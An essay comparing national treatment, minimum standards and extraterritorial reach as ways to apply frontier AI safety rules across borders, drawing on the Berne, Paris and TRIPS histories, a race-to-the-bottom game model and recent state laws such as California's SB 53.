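# National treatment, minimum standards or extraterritorial reach: how international AI safety rules could cross borders

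## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI safety rules are laws that require the developers of powerful AI models to test them, manage their dangers and report accidents. Each country writes its own rules, but developers work across several countries. Suppose a developer has its engineers in one country, trains its model on rented computers in a second, and sells access to customers in a third. The first country requires only that developers report serious incidents, the second has no AI safety law, and the third requires outside experts to test a model before its release. Which countries' rules must the developer follow?

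Some companies already split their work this way. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology groups, train models in South-East Asian data centres, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that the Beijing company Moonshot had trained a model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (roughly, "Risks rise for Chinese companies using South-East Asian computing") reports his accusation, as well as remarks by data-centre staff that many Chinese developers now train abroad and run the finished model at home. These companies went abroad for chips that American export controls keep out of China, so their choices show that training can move but not that companies would move it because of a safety rule.

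More than one country may claim authority over the same developer, or none may. Lawmakers who agree on the duties can still disagree about who must follow them. New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while California's has no such limit. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, this difference could matter if either law goes to court.

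### Three ways to carry a rule across a border

National treatment is a country's promise to treat foreigners the same under its law as its own people and firms. Each government still decides how strict its safety rules are. The *Summary of the Berne Convention*, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes this duty in copyright. Each member country must protect works from the other members as it protects the works of its own nationals. In the example, the country with the customers would hold the foreign developer to the same outside testing as domestic ones. The country with the data centre would impose no requirements on it, because it imposes none on its own firms.

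A minimum standard, or floor, is a level of protection that every party to an agreement must meet in its own law and may exceed. USPTO's *Trade-related aspects of IP rights* explains that the TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, sets floors for seven forms of intellectual property, including copyrights, patents and trade secrets. If all three countries in the example agreed to require outside testing, the developer could not avoid the tests by moving its offices and computers between them. But a floor binds only the governments that consent to it, and the country with the data centre may prefer not to join.

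Extraterritorial reach is the application of one country's law to conduct abroad, usually because the actor sells to, or affects, people inside that country. The usual example is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). Article 3 covers a company with no establishment in the Union if it processes the data of people there in order to offer them goods or services, including free ones. A country could likewise require outside testing of every AI model on sale to its residents, wherever the model was trained. It would not need another government's consent, and extraterritorial reach does not itself require equal treatment of foreign and domestic firms. But the country would need power over the developer, because a company with no sales, staff or assets there, and no need of anything the country controls, can ignore its orders.

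That power can also come from controlling the chips a company needs, wherever the company sells its products. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. The United States has only partial control for now, because its export rules deal mainly with physical goods, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Thailand or Malaysia usually breaks no law. A bill that the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 would treat remote access to a chip as an export of the chip.

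Extraterritorial reach also works better for some rules than for others. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, separates rules about products from rules about processes. California can require every car sold in the state to meet its exhaust limits, and it can check the cars at home. It has much less control over the smoke from a car factory in Nevada. Inspectors would need Nevada's permission to measure the smoke, and a ban or tariff on the factory's cars would run into constitutional limits on discrimination against out-of-state goods. A test that a model must pass before sale resembles the exhaust limit, while a rule about how a developer guards its files or uses a model inside the company is more like a limit on the factory's smoke.

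### Frontier models and the rules for them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. That level changes as the technology advances, so legislators who want a fixed threshold have used the amount of computation in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any the developer uses for later fine-tuning. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and the act requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027. The EU's AI Act uses a different category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which the European Commission says covers a small number of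 providers of the most advanced models.

The duties look similar in the EU and California. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four under article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act: providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against hackers and physical intruders. In California a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. California's act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer does not need the state's permission to release a model, but it must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release. It must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and report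 a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Outside evaluation is the least settled item. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties, but not to hire any. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). That requirement starts in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which is different from testing the model. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision for independent testing of the most capable models, but the House version of the bill lacks it. *Massachusetts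 might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the chambers had not yet agreed on the bill in early December and faced a deadline of January 5.

These laws have spread by imitation so far. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks. Imitation depends on other governments wanting the rule, and there are reasons they might not.

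### The race to the bottom as a game

A race to the bottom occurs when countries weaken rules, or decline to adopt them, to attract or keep business that stricter rules might drive away. In the usual account, which Radaelli sets out in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, one country lowers its standards to attract capital and skilled workers. Its neighbours lose business and revenue, so they lower theirs too, and every country ends up worse off than if they had coordinated. Tshilidzi Marwala raises this worry about AI in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), which warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one place may move their work to another.

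In a small game, two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for frontier models. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both countries are strict, both are safer and neither loses business to the other. A lax country with a strict neighbour does best, because it attracts investment while its neighbour's strict rules still lower the danger. The strict neighbour gets nothing, because it loses the business and remains exposed to accidents that start across the border. If both are lax, both face the danger and neither has a competitive advantage.

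If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax. A gets one point more by being lax in either case, so laxity is what game theorists call a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other side does. B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Swire retells a version by the legal scholar Richard Revesz in which two identical states start with pollution standards of seven on a ten-point scale and undercut each other down to four. They end up with the same number of factories and the same wages and taxes as before, but dirtier air.

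Part of the lax country's 4 comes from free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' restraint without exercising the same restraint. A country can free-ride even if no companies move there. If developers elsewhere hold back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, people in the lax country are safer too, though their government hasn't required the same of its own developers.

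National treatment doesn't change any of the numbers in the table. It obliges A to apply the same rule to domestic and foreign developers, but A may still choose the lax rule, and B's developers still gain by moving there. If anything, national treatment reassures them, because A has promised to treat newcomers as leniently as its own firms.

A penalty can make strictness the dominant strategy. Suppose a lax country loses an amount *p* through a fine, a trade sanction or lost sales abroad. If its neighbour is strict, the country now gets 4 − *p* from being lax and still gets 3 from being strict. If its neighbour is lax, it gets 1 − *p* from being lax and 0 from being strict. In both cases, strictness is better when *p* is greater than 1. If *p* is 1.5, for example, strictness yields 3 rather than 2.5 against a strict neighbour, and 0 rather than −0.5 against a lax one.

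This result depends on penalising a lax country even when its neighbour is also lax. Inside a federation the central government can impose that penalty, which is why Swire presents a federal minimum standard as the traditional remedy. Between sovereign countries the penalty may have to come from the neighbour, and a lax neighbour has little reason to impose it. If only strict countries impose the penalty, a country does best by matching its neighbour, whether strict or lax. Both outcomes are then stable, so two countries that start out lax can stay that way. A treaty floor without a penalty is even less effective, because a signatory that quietly violates it gets the payoff of 4.

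These payoffs are assumptions. If moving is expensive, or if developers care more about chips, electricity and staff than about safety law, the payoff of 4 may be only 2, and a country with a strict neighbour would do better to be strict itself. Radaelli doubts that governments often run such races, and Sokolovskyi (2020), in *Is Race to the bottom is modeled as Prisoner’s dilemma?*, questions whether the prisoner's dilemma describes them correctly.

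Scholars also disagree about whether looser rules are a bad result. Swire distinguishes a "race to laxity", in which rules get looser, from a "race to undesirability", in which the outcome is worse. Revesz accepted that competition would loosen American environmental rules but argued that this would be efficient, because each state would trade clean air against wages as its residents preferred. His economic model assumes that pollution stays in the state that makes it, that officials can measure costs and benefits, and that they act on their citizens' wishes. Swire disputes all three assumptions. The assumption about borders looks weakest for frontier AI, since a cyberattack by a model that one country failed to regulate can hit computers in any other country.

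### Governments racing and companies racing

People in the AI industry usually use "the race" differently, to mean the competition to develop AI. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the American government to back international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports their reasoning that no company or country can slow development alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be safer if all slowed down, but any one that slows alone risks losing to its rivals.

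Competition between companies and competition between governments require different remedies. Companies compete for customers, talent and technical leads, and a government can change how the firms under its authority compete by binding all of them at once. National treatment helps by preventing a foreign firm in the same market from gaining an advantage through looser rules. Governments compete through the rules they choose, and no domestic law can bind another government. Either kind of competition can occur without the other. For example, two companies can rush to release models under one strict law, and two governments can compete to attract a single developer.

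In practice they reinforce each other. Axios describes a fear among American developers and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. A government with that fear might keep its rules loose even if no company had threatened to leave, so that its own developers can move quickly. In the table, the fear raises the reward for laxity against a strict rival. If that reward were 6 instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 3 to make strictness the better reply.

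### Treaties that combine the approaches

Governments can combine these approaches. The Berne Convention pairs national treatment with minimum standards, including a general rule that copyright must last at least 50 years after the author's death. TRIPS sets its own minimum standards, includes national treatment, and adds most-favoured-nation treatment, under which any advantage that a member gives to the nationals of one country must go to the nationals of every other member. It also requires WTO members that never joined Berne to follow most of Berne's substantive rules, but not those on authors' moral rights, such as the right to claim authorship of a work.

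Rules for frontier AI could combine all three approaches. A group of countries might agree on minimum standards for testing and incident reports, treat one another's developers equally in any rules beyond that minimum, and close their markets to models from anywhere that fell short of it. Losing access to those markets would then be the penalty in the game, provided that a developer valued the members' customers more than its freedom from the rules.

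## The case for national treatment, as in the Berne Convention

For much of the nineteenth century, a publisher could legally reprint a foreign novel without paying its author, because copyright usually stopped at the border. Brussels printers sold cheap editions of French novels until Belgium and France signed a treaty in 1852. American publishers reprinted Charles Dickens for decades because the United States gave copyright only to its own citizens and residents.

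Governments first dealt with the problem through bilateral treaties, and by the 1880s Europe had many of them, with differing terms. WIPO's *The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1986) reprints the minutes of a conference that met in Berne in September 1884 to draft a general treaty. Numa Droz, the Swiss minister who opened the conference, mentioned a country that had recently signed 25 bilateral agreements. A writer from that country might have to register a book and deposit copies 25 times to protect it in all the countries covered.

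The German delegates asked whether the conference should skip national treatment and write a single copyright code for every member. Several speakers liked the idea but thought it premature. The Swiss jurist A. d'Orelli argued that copyright laws reflected national character and were still changing. His colleague Louis Ruchonnet proposed a resolution that the countries should first found a union that as many states as possible could join at once. Uniformity could come later, because the laws differed so much that a common code might delay any agreement for a long time. Ten countries signed the convention in 1886.

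### One novel in two countries

Suppose a novelist from country A publishes a book there and dies in 2000. Country A protects books for 50 years after the author's death and country B for 70. A publisher in B wants to print the novel without asking the heirs.

Article 5(1) of the current text, which WIPO publishes, gives the heirs two sets of rights in B. The first is national treatment, which means whatever rights B's law gives its own nationals. The second is the rights that the convention itself grants, such as the exclusive right to authorise copies and translations, which B owes the heirs even if its own authors lack them.

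Article 5(2) forbids B to make the heirs register the book or complete any other formality. B may still require this of its own authors, because each country's domestic law governs works that originate there. Foreigners can therefore be better off than locals. In the United States, the owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement, but the owner of a foreign work does not have to.

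Article 7(8) can leave foreigners worse off. B's law decides how long copyright lasts in B, but unless B legislates otherwise, the term can't exceed the one in the book's country of origin. The heirs of a novelist from B who also died in 2000 keep copyright in B until the end of 2070. The heirs from A lose theirs in B at the end of 2050, when it runs out in A. Copyright lawyers call this the comparison of terms. It is a form of reciprocity, since how long the heirs from A keep copyright in B depends on how long it lasts in A.

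The French delegates opposed this rule in 1884. Louis Ulbach complained that France had offered foreign authors more than French authors received abroad, and predicted that plain national treatment would move other countries towards France's 50-year term faster. The Swedish delegate replied that Sweden could not join a union that obliged it to protect works already out of copyright in their country of origin. The committee first split evenly and later adopted the rule by six votes to three.

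Article 19 lets authors claim any greater protection that a member's law provides. The convention would let B allow some free copying for teaching, but if B makes schools pay to reprint a chapter, the heirs can ask for payment too. A novelist from B gets no such payment in A unless A's law provides it, because A must respect the convention's minimum rights but doesn't have to match B's law.

### How the minimum rights grew

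Berne combined national treatment with minimum requirements from the start. The *Berne Convention, 1886* gave authors an exclusive right of translation for ten years after publication, and it admitted new countries only if their domestic law protected the rights it covered. Sweden had asked for a minimum term on translation because its law gave foreigners little protection and it could not go as far as France. With a fixed minimum, a reluctant country knew the most it would have to concede.

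Later revisions raised the minimum:

| | 1886 | 1908 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formalities** | Those of the country of origin | None | None |
| **Translation right** | Ten years from publication | As long as copyright in the original | As long as copyright in the original |
| **Length of copyright** | Each country's own term, but no longer than in the country of origin | Author's life plus 50 years, where domestic law allows | Author's life plus 50 years |

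The *Berlin Act, 1908* (1908) put treaty rights beside national treatment in the central article and obliged members to protect every kind of work on its list. But its 50-year term bound a country only as far as that country's existing law allowed, and a signatory could keep the older rules on any point it wasn't ready to change. *The Berne Convention* (1948) dropped the exception for existing national law from the general term. By then the treaty also covered radio broadcasts and public recitations, and gave authors a right to object to distortions of their work that would harm their reputation.

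Every change needed the members' unanimous consent, but the minimum still rose, which is the best evidence for Ruchonnet's plan of union first and uniformity later. It rose slowly, and the members took 62 years to make a common general term of protection binding.

### Equal treatment without a patent law

The Paris Convention of 1883, which covers patents, trademarks and industrial designs, is a purer test. Its drafters removed nearly everything that countries disagreed about. *The 1883 Paris Convention and the Impossible Unification of Industrial Property* (Galvez-Behar, 2020) traces how the sixty resolutions of an 1878 congress shrank to a draft of about fifteen articles. The draft omitted the three main disputes over patents: whether officials should examine an invention before granting a patent, whether the patent owner had to use the invention, and whether a government could force the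 owner to license it.

Eleven states signed the Paris Convention in 1883, among them the Netherlands, which had abolished its patent law in 1869, and Switzerland, which had none. Under national treatment, neither a French nor a Dutch engineer could patent a new machine in Amsterdam, but the Dutch engineer could patent one in Paris on the same terms as a Frenchman. WIPO's *Summary of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property (1883)* lists two elements besides national treatment: some common rules, and a right of priority, which gives an inventor who has applied in one member country a period in which to apply in the others. Neither required the Dutch or the Swiss to grant patents.

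*Industrialization without national patents* (Schiff, 1971) examined the two countries' industries and inventions during the years when they had no patents. Mises Wire, a free-market outlet, reports the conclusion that it is "difficult to avoid the impression" that the lack of patents helped development more than it hindered it.

*How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser, 2003) uses exhibits at two world's fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, because patent counts cannot measure innovation in a country that grants no patents. Moser classified 32,952 exhibits from the fairs' catalogues by country and industry. Committees in each country had chosen the exhibits for novelty and usefulness, whether or not they were patented, and juries had given medals to the best.

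The exhibits suggest that countries could invent without patent laws. Moser counts both Switzerland and Denmark as patentless. Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants to London, second only to Belgium's 117, and ranked third in top medals per head. Denmark came in the middle with 37 exhibits per million. Moser found no evidence that patent laws increased innovation, but strong evidence that they changed its direction. About a quarter of the Swiss and Danish exhibits were scientific instruments, against 8 per cent of Britain's. Instrument makers could often protect their methods by keeping them secret, while makers of factory machinery depended on patents. Food processing also relied on secrecy, and its share of Dutch exhibits rose from 11 per cent before the country abolished patents to 37 per cent afterwards.

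These results have limits, some of which Moser points out. The regressions rest on 22 observations of Northern European countries, and every country without patents was small, so it is hard to separate the effect of having no patents from the effect of size. Both fairs also took place before the Paris Convention, so the study is evidence about the absence of patent laws, not the effect of equal treatment. Moser also suggests that freedom to copy foreign inventions may have made up for weaker incentives at home. That advantage depends on other countries continuing to invent.

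Swiss manufacturers took advantage of national treatment. Penrose (1951) reports in *The Economics of the International Patent System* that Swiss inventors took out surprisingly many patents per head abroad while industries at home opposed giving foreigners the same protection. Other countries eventually objected. Germany pressed for a Swiss patent law to protect German chemical companies, and the Swiss risked losing their place in the Paris Union and, with it, their patents abroad.

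Switzerland introduced patent protection in stages. Chachereau explains in *Correcting the Potentially too Restrictive Consequences of the Patent System* that the first Swiss patent law, in 1888, excluded chemical substances and processes because it required inventors to represent their inventions with a three-dimensional model. A second law followed in 1907, after Germany had raised the matter in tariff negotiations. Equal treatment had allowed the Netherlands to offer no patent protection for nearly thirty years, until it brought patents back in 1912. Outside pressure did much to end the lack of protection in Switzerland.

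### The long American absence

The United States joined the Paris Union in 1887 but stayed out of the Berne Convention for a century. In its reply to the Swiss invitation, it explained that papermakers, type founders, printers and binders, as well as authors, had a stake in a book, and that customs duties would complicate any agreement.

Congress protected those interests in the Chace Act of 1891. The act opened American copyright to authors from countries that gave Americans copyright on substantially the same basis as their own citizens. But a book qualified only if printers had set its type in the United States. This condition applied to everyone, but it placed almost no burden on American authors, because their publishers already printed at home. A British author had to arrange a second typesetting in the United States by the day the book came out in London.

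Although the United States was not a member of the Berne Union, the 1908 text let an American gain protection throughout the Union by publishing a book first in a member country, or there and in the United States at the same time. At the 1884 conference a German delegate, Dambach, had warned that a generous rule of this kind would favour countries that stayed outside, while Ulbach had thought it would encourage them to join. The American experience supports Dambach's view. In 1914 Britain, whose writers suffered most from the typesetting condition, proposed a protocol that let members restrict protection for authors from any outside country that did not adequately protect members' authors. Even so, the United States did not join until 1989, when it was a major exporter of films, music and software and wanted stronger protection for them abroad.

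Both episodes matter for AI. An agreement that gives outsiders the benefits of membership removes one of their reasons to join, and a rule that treats everyone alike on paper can still burden mainly foreigners.

### The argument for frontier AI

The first argument for national treatment is sovereignty. How much danger a society accepts in return for a new technology is a political choice, and supporters want each country's own legislature to make it. Penrose quotes a Swiss government report of 1886, the year of the Berne Convention, that opposed uniform standards for inventions because countries' economic needs differed widely. A government today that has no frontier developer and little money to supervise one could make a similar argument. It may sensibly want a different law from California's, and national treatment does not require it to defend that choice to anyone, provided it applies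 the law evenly.

National treatment is also easy to negotiate. A common minimum standard for frontier models would require governments to agree on which models it covers, what tests they must pass, who may run the tests and how often to revise the requirements. Even American states with similar laws disagree about outside evaluation. An equal-treatment clause doesn't require agreement on any of these points. Governments could sign it while their domestic laws were still changing, and this flexibility persuaded the delegates in Berne.

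Differences between national laws can also show governments what works. Moser could study the effect of patents only because nineteenth-century patent laws differed so much. In copyright today, Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention lets each country make exceptions to the right to control copying, within limits. Akinsooto's *Scraping By* describes three approaches to developers who copy books and articles to train AI models. An American court has accepted such copying as fair use, Japan permits it if the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself, and the European Union lets copyright owners opt out. Akinsooto argues that the American and Japanese rules break the convention's limits. A defender of national treatment could reply that three large experiments are under way, each of which must cover foreign authors too.

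The argument for letting countries experiment with different rules is weaker for catastrophic risk. If Japan's copyright exception turns out badly, authors lose income and the Diet can amend the law, but a country that leaves dangerous models untested may cause harm abroad that no amendment would undo. Variety is most useful where mistakes are small and affect only the country that makes them, as with the format of an incident report or the choice between two ways to audit a company.

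The last argument is that national treatment guards against protectionism. Safety is an easy excuse for shutting out foreign rivals, and frontier AI is valuable enough to tempt governments to use it. A government could require an expensive test only for foreign models, or let a state laboratory examine domestic models in a week and foreign ones in a year. Developers would then have reason to distrust all safety rules, including the sound ones. Equal treatment helps a government show that it is serious about safety, because its own companies have to meet the same requirements.

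Trade law already contains this principle. Article III of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, first signed in 1947, requires a country to treat imported products no less favourably than like domestic ones. The General Agreement on Trade in Services applies a similar duty to the services each member has agreed to list. Under its Article XVII, even identical rules count as less favourable treatment if they tilt competition towards domestic suppliers, a test that an American typesetting condition would struggle to meet.

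Newer agreements extend the principle to software. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, forbids less favourable treatment of "digital products" from other members. These products include computer programs. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada uses nearly the same wording. It is less clear whether either clause covers a model that customers use over the internet without downloading it, because such access looks more like a service than a product.

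The American government now asks for similar promises on behalf of its technology companies. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services, including its rules for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The promise not to discriminate is national treatment. The promise about barriers goes further, because the American government could consider a rule unnecessary even if it burdened everyone equally. A government that wants to keep its freedom to regulate would do well to promise only national treatment.

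### A draft clause

A national-treatment clause for frontier AI could be one sentence long:

> Each party shall apply the same safety requirements, in law and in practice, to frontier models from the other parties, and to their developers, as to its own.

Suppose Japan and Canada adopted a national treatment clause, and Japan required outside experts to test every frontier model before its sale. A Canadian developer that wanted Japanese customers would have to pass the test, and Japan would have to offer it the same examiners, fees and deadlines as a Japanese developer. Japan would break the clause if it tested only foreign models. A rule that all tests take place in Japanese data centres would probably also break the clause, if Japanese developers already worked there and Canadian developers had to move their models across the Pacific.

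Under a national treatment clause, Canada could have no testing law even if Japan had one, and it would not have to explain this to Japan. A Japanese developer could then sell an untested model in Toronto as freely as a Canadian developer could. If Canada later introduced its own tests, it would not have to accept the results of Japan's, since recognising another country's certificates takes a separate agreement. The clause would not oblige either government to share incident reports, and it would give Japan no say over a dangerous model that a Canadian company built and used only in Canada.

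Most of the disputes would be over the words "in practice". If a smaller country copied California's revenue threshold, its rules might apply to several American companies and none of its own. The Americans could call that discrimination in effect. The country could answer that large developers build the most dangerous models and that any domestic company would face the same duties once it grew. A panel of judges would have to decide whether the threshold tracked danger or nationality. A threshold based on what a model can do would be easier to defend than one based on revenue, though harder to measure.

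Security is a second difficulty. Australia barred the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, and few governments would promise to trust a rival power's models as much as their own. Trade agreements make exceptions for essential security interests, and an AI clause would need one too. But because frontier models are themselves a security matter, a broad exception could excuse almost any discrimination, while a narrow one might keep the United States and China from signing. The clause would be easiest to agree among countries that already trust one another, which need it least.

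### Whether equality can start from zero

An obvious objection is that two countries with no rules would satisfy the draft clause. The Dutch did the equivalent for decades by having no patent law. A country that is content to leave frontier models unregulated loses nothing by signing and may gain, because its developers acquire a right to equal treatment in every stricter market.

An AI agreement could exclude countries with no relevant rules by copying the entry condition of the 1886 Berne Convention, which admitted only countries whose own law protected authors but did not set a detailed standard. The agreement could require members to have some law on frontier models, such as a duty to report serious accidents. This would already be a small minimum standard, and governments would have to decide which laws were sufficient. A country could still pass a law that left out the industry its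 neighbours cared about most, as Switzerland did in 1888 with a patent statute that required a physical model.

Supporters make the more ambitious reply that equal treatment makes agreed minimums possible later. Their main example is Berne. Once French authors had a right to equal treatment in every member country, they gained directly whenever one of those countries improved its law. Publishers and composers elsewhere had the same interest. Organised groups in many countries therefore pressed each revision conference for more protection, and governments could raise the minimum knowing that their own authors would benefit abroad.

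The reply is weaker for AI, because Berne equalises rights, while the draft clause would equalise duties. A French novelist wants strong copyright in Italy, but an AI developer that sells there would usually prefer light testing rules. It would use its right to equal treatment to resist special burdens, and would have no reason to ask for stricter rules. Strict testing benefits the public at large, most of whom will never lobby a foreign parliament. Developers, as the best-organised group, could therefore push the minimum down.

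A developer that must already test its models at home may want rivals abroad to bear the same cost, and some industry employees have asked for international coordination. A legislature also has less excuse not to act when foreign firms in the home market face the same rules. This helps most in a country with many customers and much less in one whose developers sell mainly abroad.

Timing is a harder problem to fix. The countries that signed in 1886 planned the first revision conference for within six years of the convention's entry into force, but it met after nine. Delegates in 1908 wanted the next conference within ten years, but it took twenty, partly because of a world war. The conference planned for 1935 met in 1948. Authors could wait because their books did not change after publication. A frontier model can be out of date within a year, so governments that agree to national treatment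 now and leave minimum standards for later would have to revise their agreement much faster than the Berne Union ever did.

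## The case for minimum standards, as in the TRIPS agreement

In 1970 India passed a patent law that let inventors protect a way of making a medicine but not the medicine itself. An Indian company that found another way to make a foreign drug could sell it without the inventor's permission. India did not belong to the Paris Convention at the time, but the convention's rule of equal treatment would have made little difference to foreign inventors, because Indians could not patent medicines either.

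Companies that exported drugs, films and software found both older conventions too weak. The Paris Convention set no minimum length or scope for patents. The Berne Convention gave authors minimum rights but had no effective way to enforce them. From 1948 one member could take another to the International Court of Justice over a breach, but none ever did. In the early 1980s governments tried to revise the Paris Convention, but developing countries wanted weaker obligations and the talks ended without agreement.

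The exporters, led by American companies, pressed their governments to move the subject into trade negotiations, where countries could exchange concessions in unrelated fields. A government that saw nothing to gain from foreign patents might accept them in return for easier sales of its textiles and farm goods, and would put those sales at risk if it later broke the agreement. Refusing could also bring penalties. In 1988 the United States placed punitive tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines.

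India resisted until 1989, when Rajiv Gandhi's government agreed to negotiate common minimum standards. Critics called this the "Geneva Surrender", as The Wire's *Is India Going Soft on Protecting IP Rights Relating to Genetic Resources* recalls, and officials justified it by saying that India would otherwise have been isolated. The negotiations ended in 1994 with the treaties that created the World Trade Organization. To join, a country had to accept nearly all of them, including TRIPS.

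### From the standard to the penalty

Article 1.1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (1994) sets minimum standards that members may exceed, and lets each member decide how to implement them in its own law. For example, patents must last at least 20 years from the date of application.

Article 3 repeats the national treatment rule, with the exceptions that Berne and Paris already allowed. Article 4 adds most-favoured-nation treatment, which applies immediately and without conditions. Suppose Korea promised American drug companies two extra years of patent protection that Korean companies did not get. National treatment would not help a Swiss company, because it only guarantees foreigners treatment as good as locals receive. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, the Swiss company would get the two years as well, because any advantage given to one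 country's nationals must extend to other members' nationals. Exceptions to Article 4 include Berne's comparison of terms and some older treaties.

Article 4 of TRIPS spreads stronger protection for intellectual property. A similar clause in an AI safety agreement would tend to spread leniency, because an advantage to a developer is usually a lighter duty. If Japan excused American developers from a test, it would have to excuse Canadian ones too. An AI agreement that borrowed Article 4 would therefore also need minimum standards.

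Article 9.1 of TRIPS incorporates most of the Berne Convention's rules. The rules changed little, but a country that broke them could now be challenged through the WTO's dispute settlement system.

Articles 41 to 61 deal with enforcement, which the older conventions had largely left to each country. Judges must have the power to demand evidence, stop an infringement and award damages. Customs officers must be able to hold suspected counterfeits at the border when the owner applies, and wilful piracy "on a commercial scale" must be a crime. Under Article 41.5, however, no country has to set up special courts, or spend more on intellectual property than on the rest of its law enforcement.

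The same obligations apply to everyone in the end, as the NUS Centre for International Law (2016) explains, but Articles 65 and 66 give poorer countries more time:

| Members | Date for most obligations | Date for product patents in newly covered fields |
|---|---|---|
| **Developed countries** | 1996 | 1996 |
| **Developing countries** | 2000 | 2005 |
| **Least-developed countries** | 2006, since extended to 2034 | As for their other obligations, with a separate extension for medicines |

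Poorer countries got no such delay in applying equal treatment. A developing country also could not use the waiting period to move its law further from the standards. The process is still going on. In November 2026 the council that oversees TRIPS finished reviewing Samoa's legislation and began reviewing Vanuatu's, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026).

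Article 64 sends disputes to the WTO's general dispute system, which can authorize penalties. The two governments first have to talk. If they can't settle within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to judge the case. The panel's report binds the parties once the WTO's members adopt it, which they do unless every member objects, including the winner. Before 1995 the loser could block a report alone. A country that does not comply within a reasonable time can offer compensation. If that fails, the winner may ask for permission to withdraw trade benefits equal to its loss, if necessary in a different field. For example, it could respond to a patent violation by raising tariffs on the other country's shirts.

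Rich countries have brought most WTO disputes over TRIPS. *A Review of WTO Disputes on TRIPS* (Syam, 2022) counted 42 disputes by early 2022, 26 of them brought by the United States and the European Union. Fifteen complaints were against developing countries and none were against the least developed countries.

### India's patent mailbox

India used the full delay for medicines, until 2005. Patents cover only new inventions, and a drug invented in 1996 would no longer count as new by the time India began to examine it. Article 70.8 therefore required countries that used the delay to accept applications in a "mailbox" from 1 January 1995, record their filing dates and later judge each invention as of that date. Article 70.9 added up to five years of exclusive marketing rights for a mailbox drug that had a patent in another member country and approval for sale in both countries.

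India's president created a mailbox for patent applications by emergency ordinance on 31 December 1994. The ordinance expired in March 1995. A bill to replace it passed the lower house, went to a committee of the upper house, and lapsed when Parliament was dissolved in May 1996. Meanwhile, the government told the patent office to keep accepting applications and set them aside. The United States complained in July 1996.

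India argued that the mailbox worked. By October 1997 it held 1,924 applications, 531 of them from American applicants, and the patent office had rejected none. The WTO's court of appeal, the Appellate Body, still ruled against India in *India – Patent Protection* (1997). India's Patents Act required officials to send applications to an examiner and to refuse any for a medicine. The judges doubted that an internal instruction, whose text India never produced, could override a statute. A rival company might have had the applications thrown out in court. India also needed to have a legal system for marketing rights already in place, even if nobody yet qualified for them.

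The judges also limited what they required of India. The panel had wanted a mailbox that removed any reasonable doubt about later patents, but the Appellate Body refused to read that into the text. The panel itself declined a US request to suggest that India copy a settlement with Pakistan, because Article 1.1 left the method of implementation to India.

In 1999 the Indian Parliament passed the missing law, and in 2005, the agreement's deadline, India began to grant patents on medicines. The minimum standards had worked as their supporters hoped. India, a large democracy, changed a law that its politicians cared about, after an earlier attempt had failed, and the United States did not have to retaliate.

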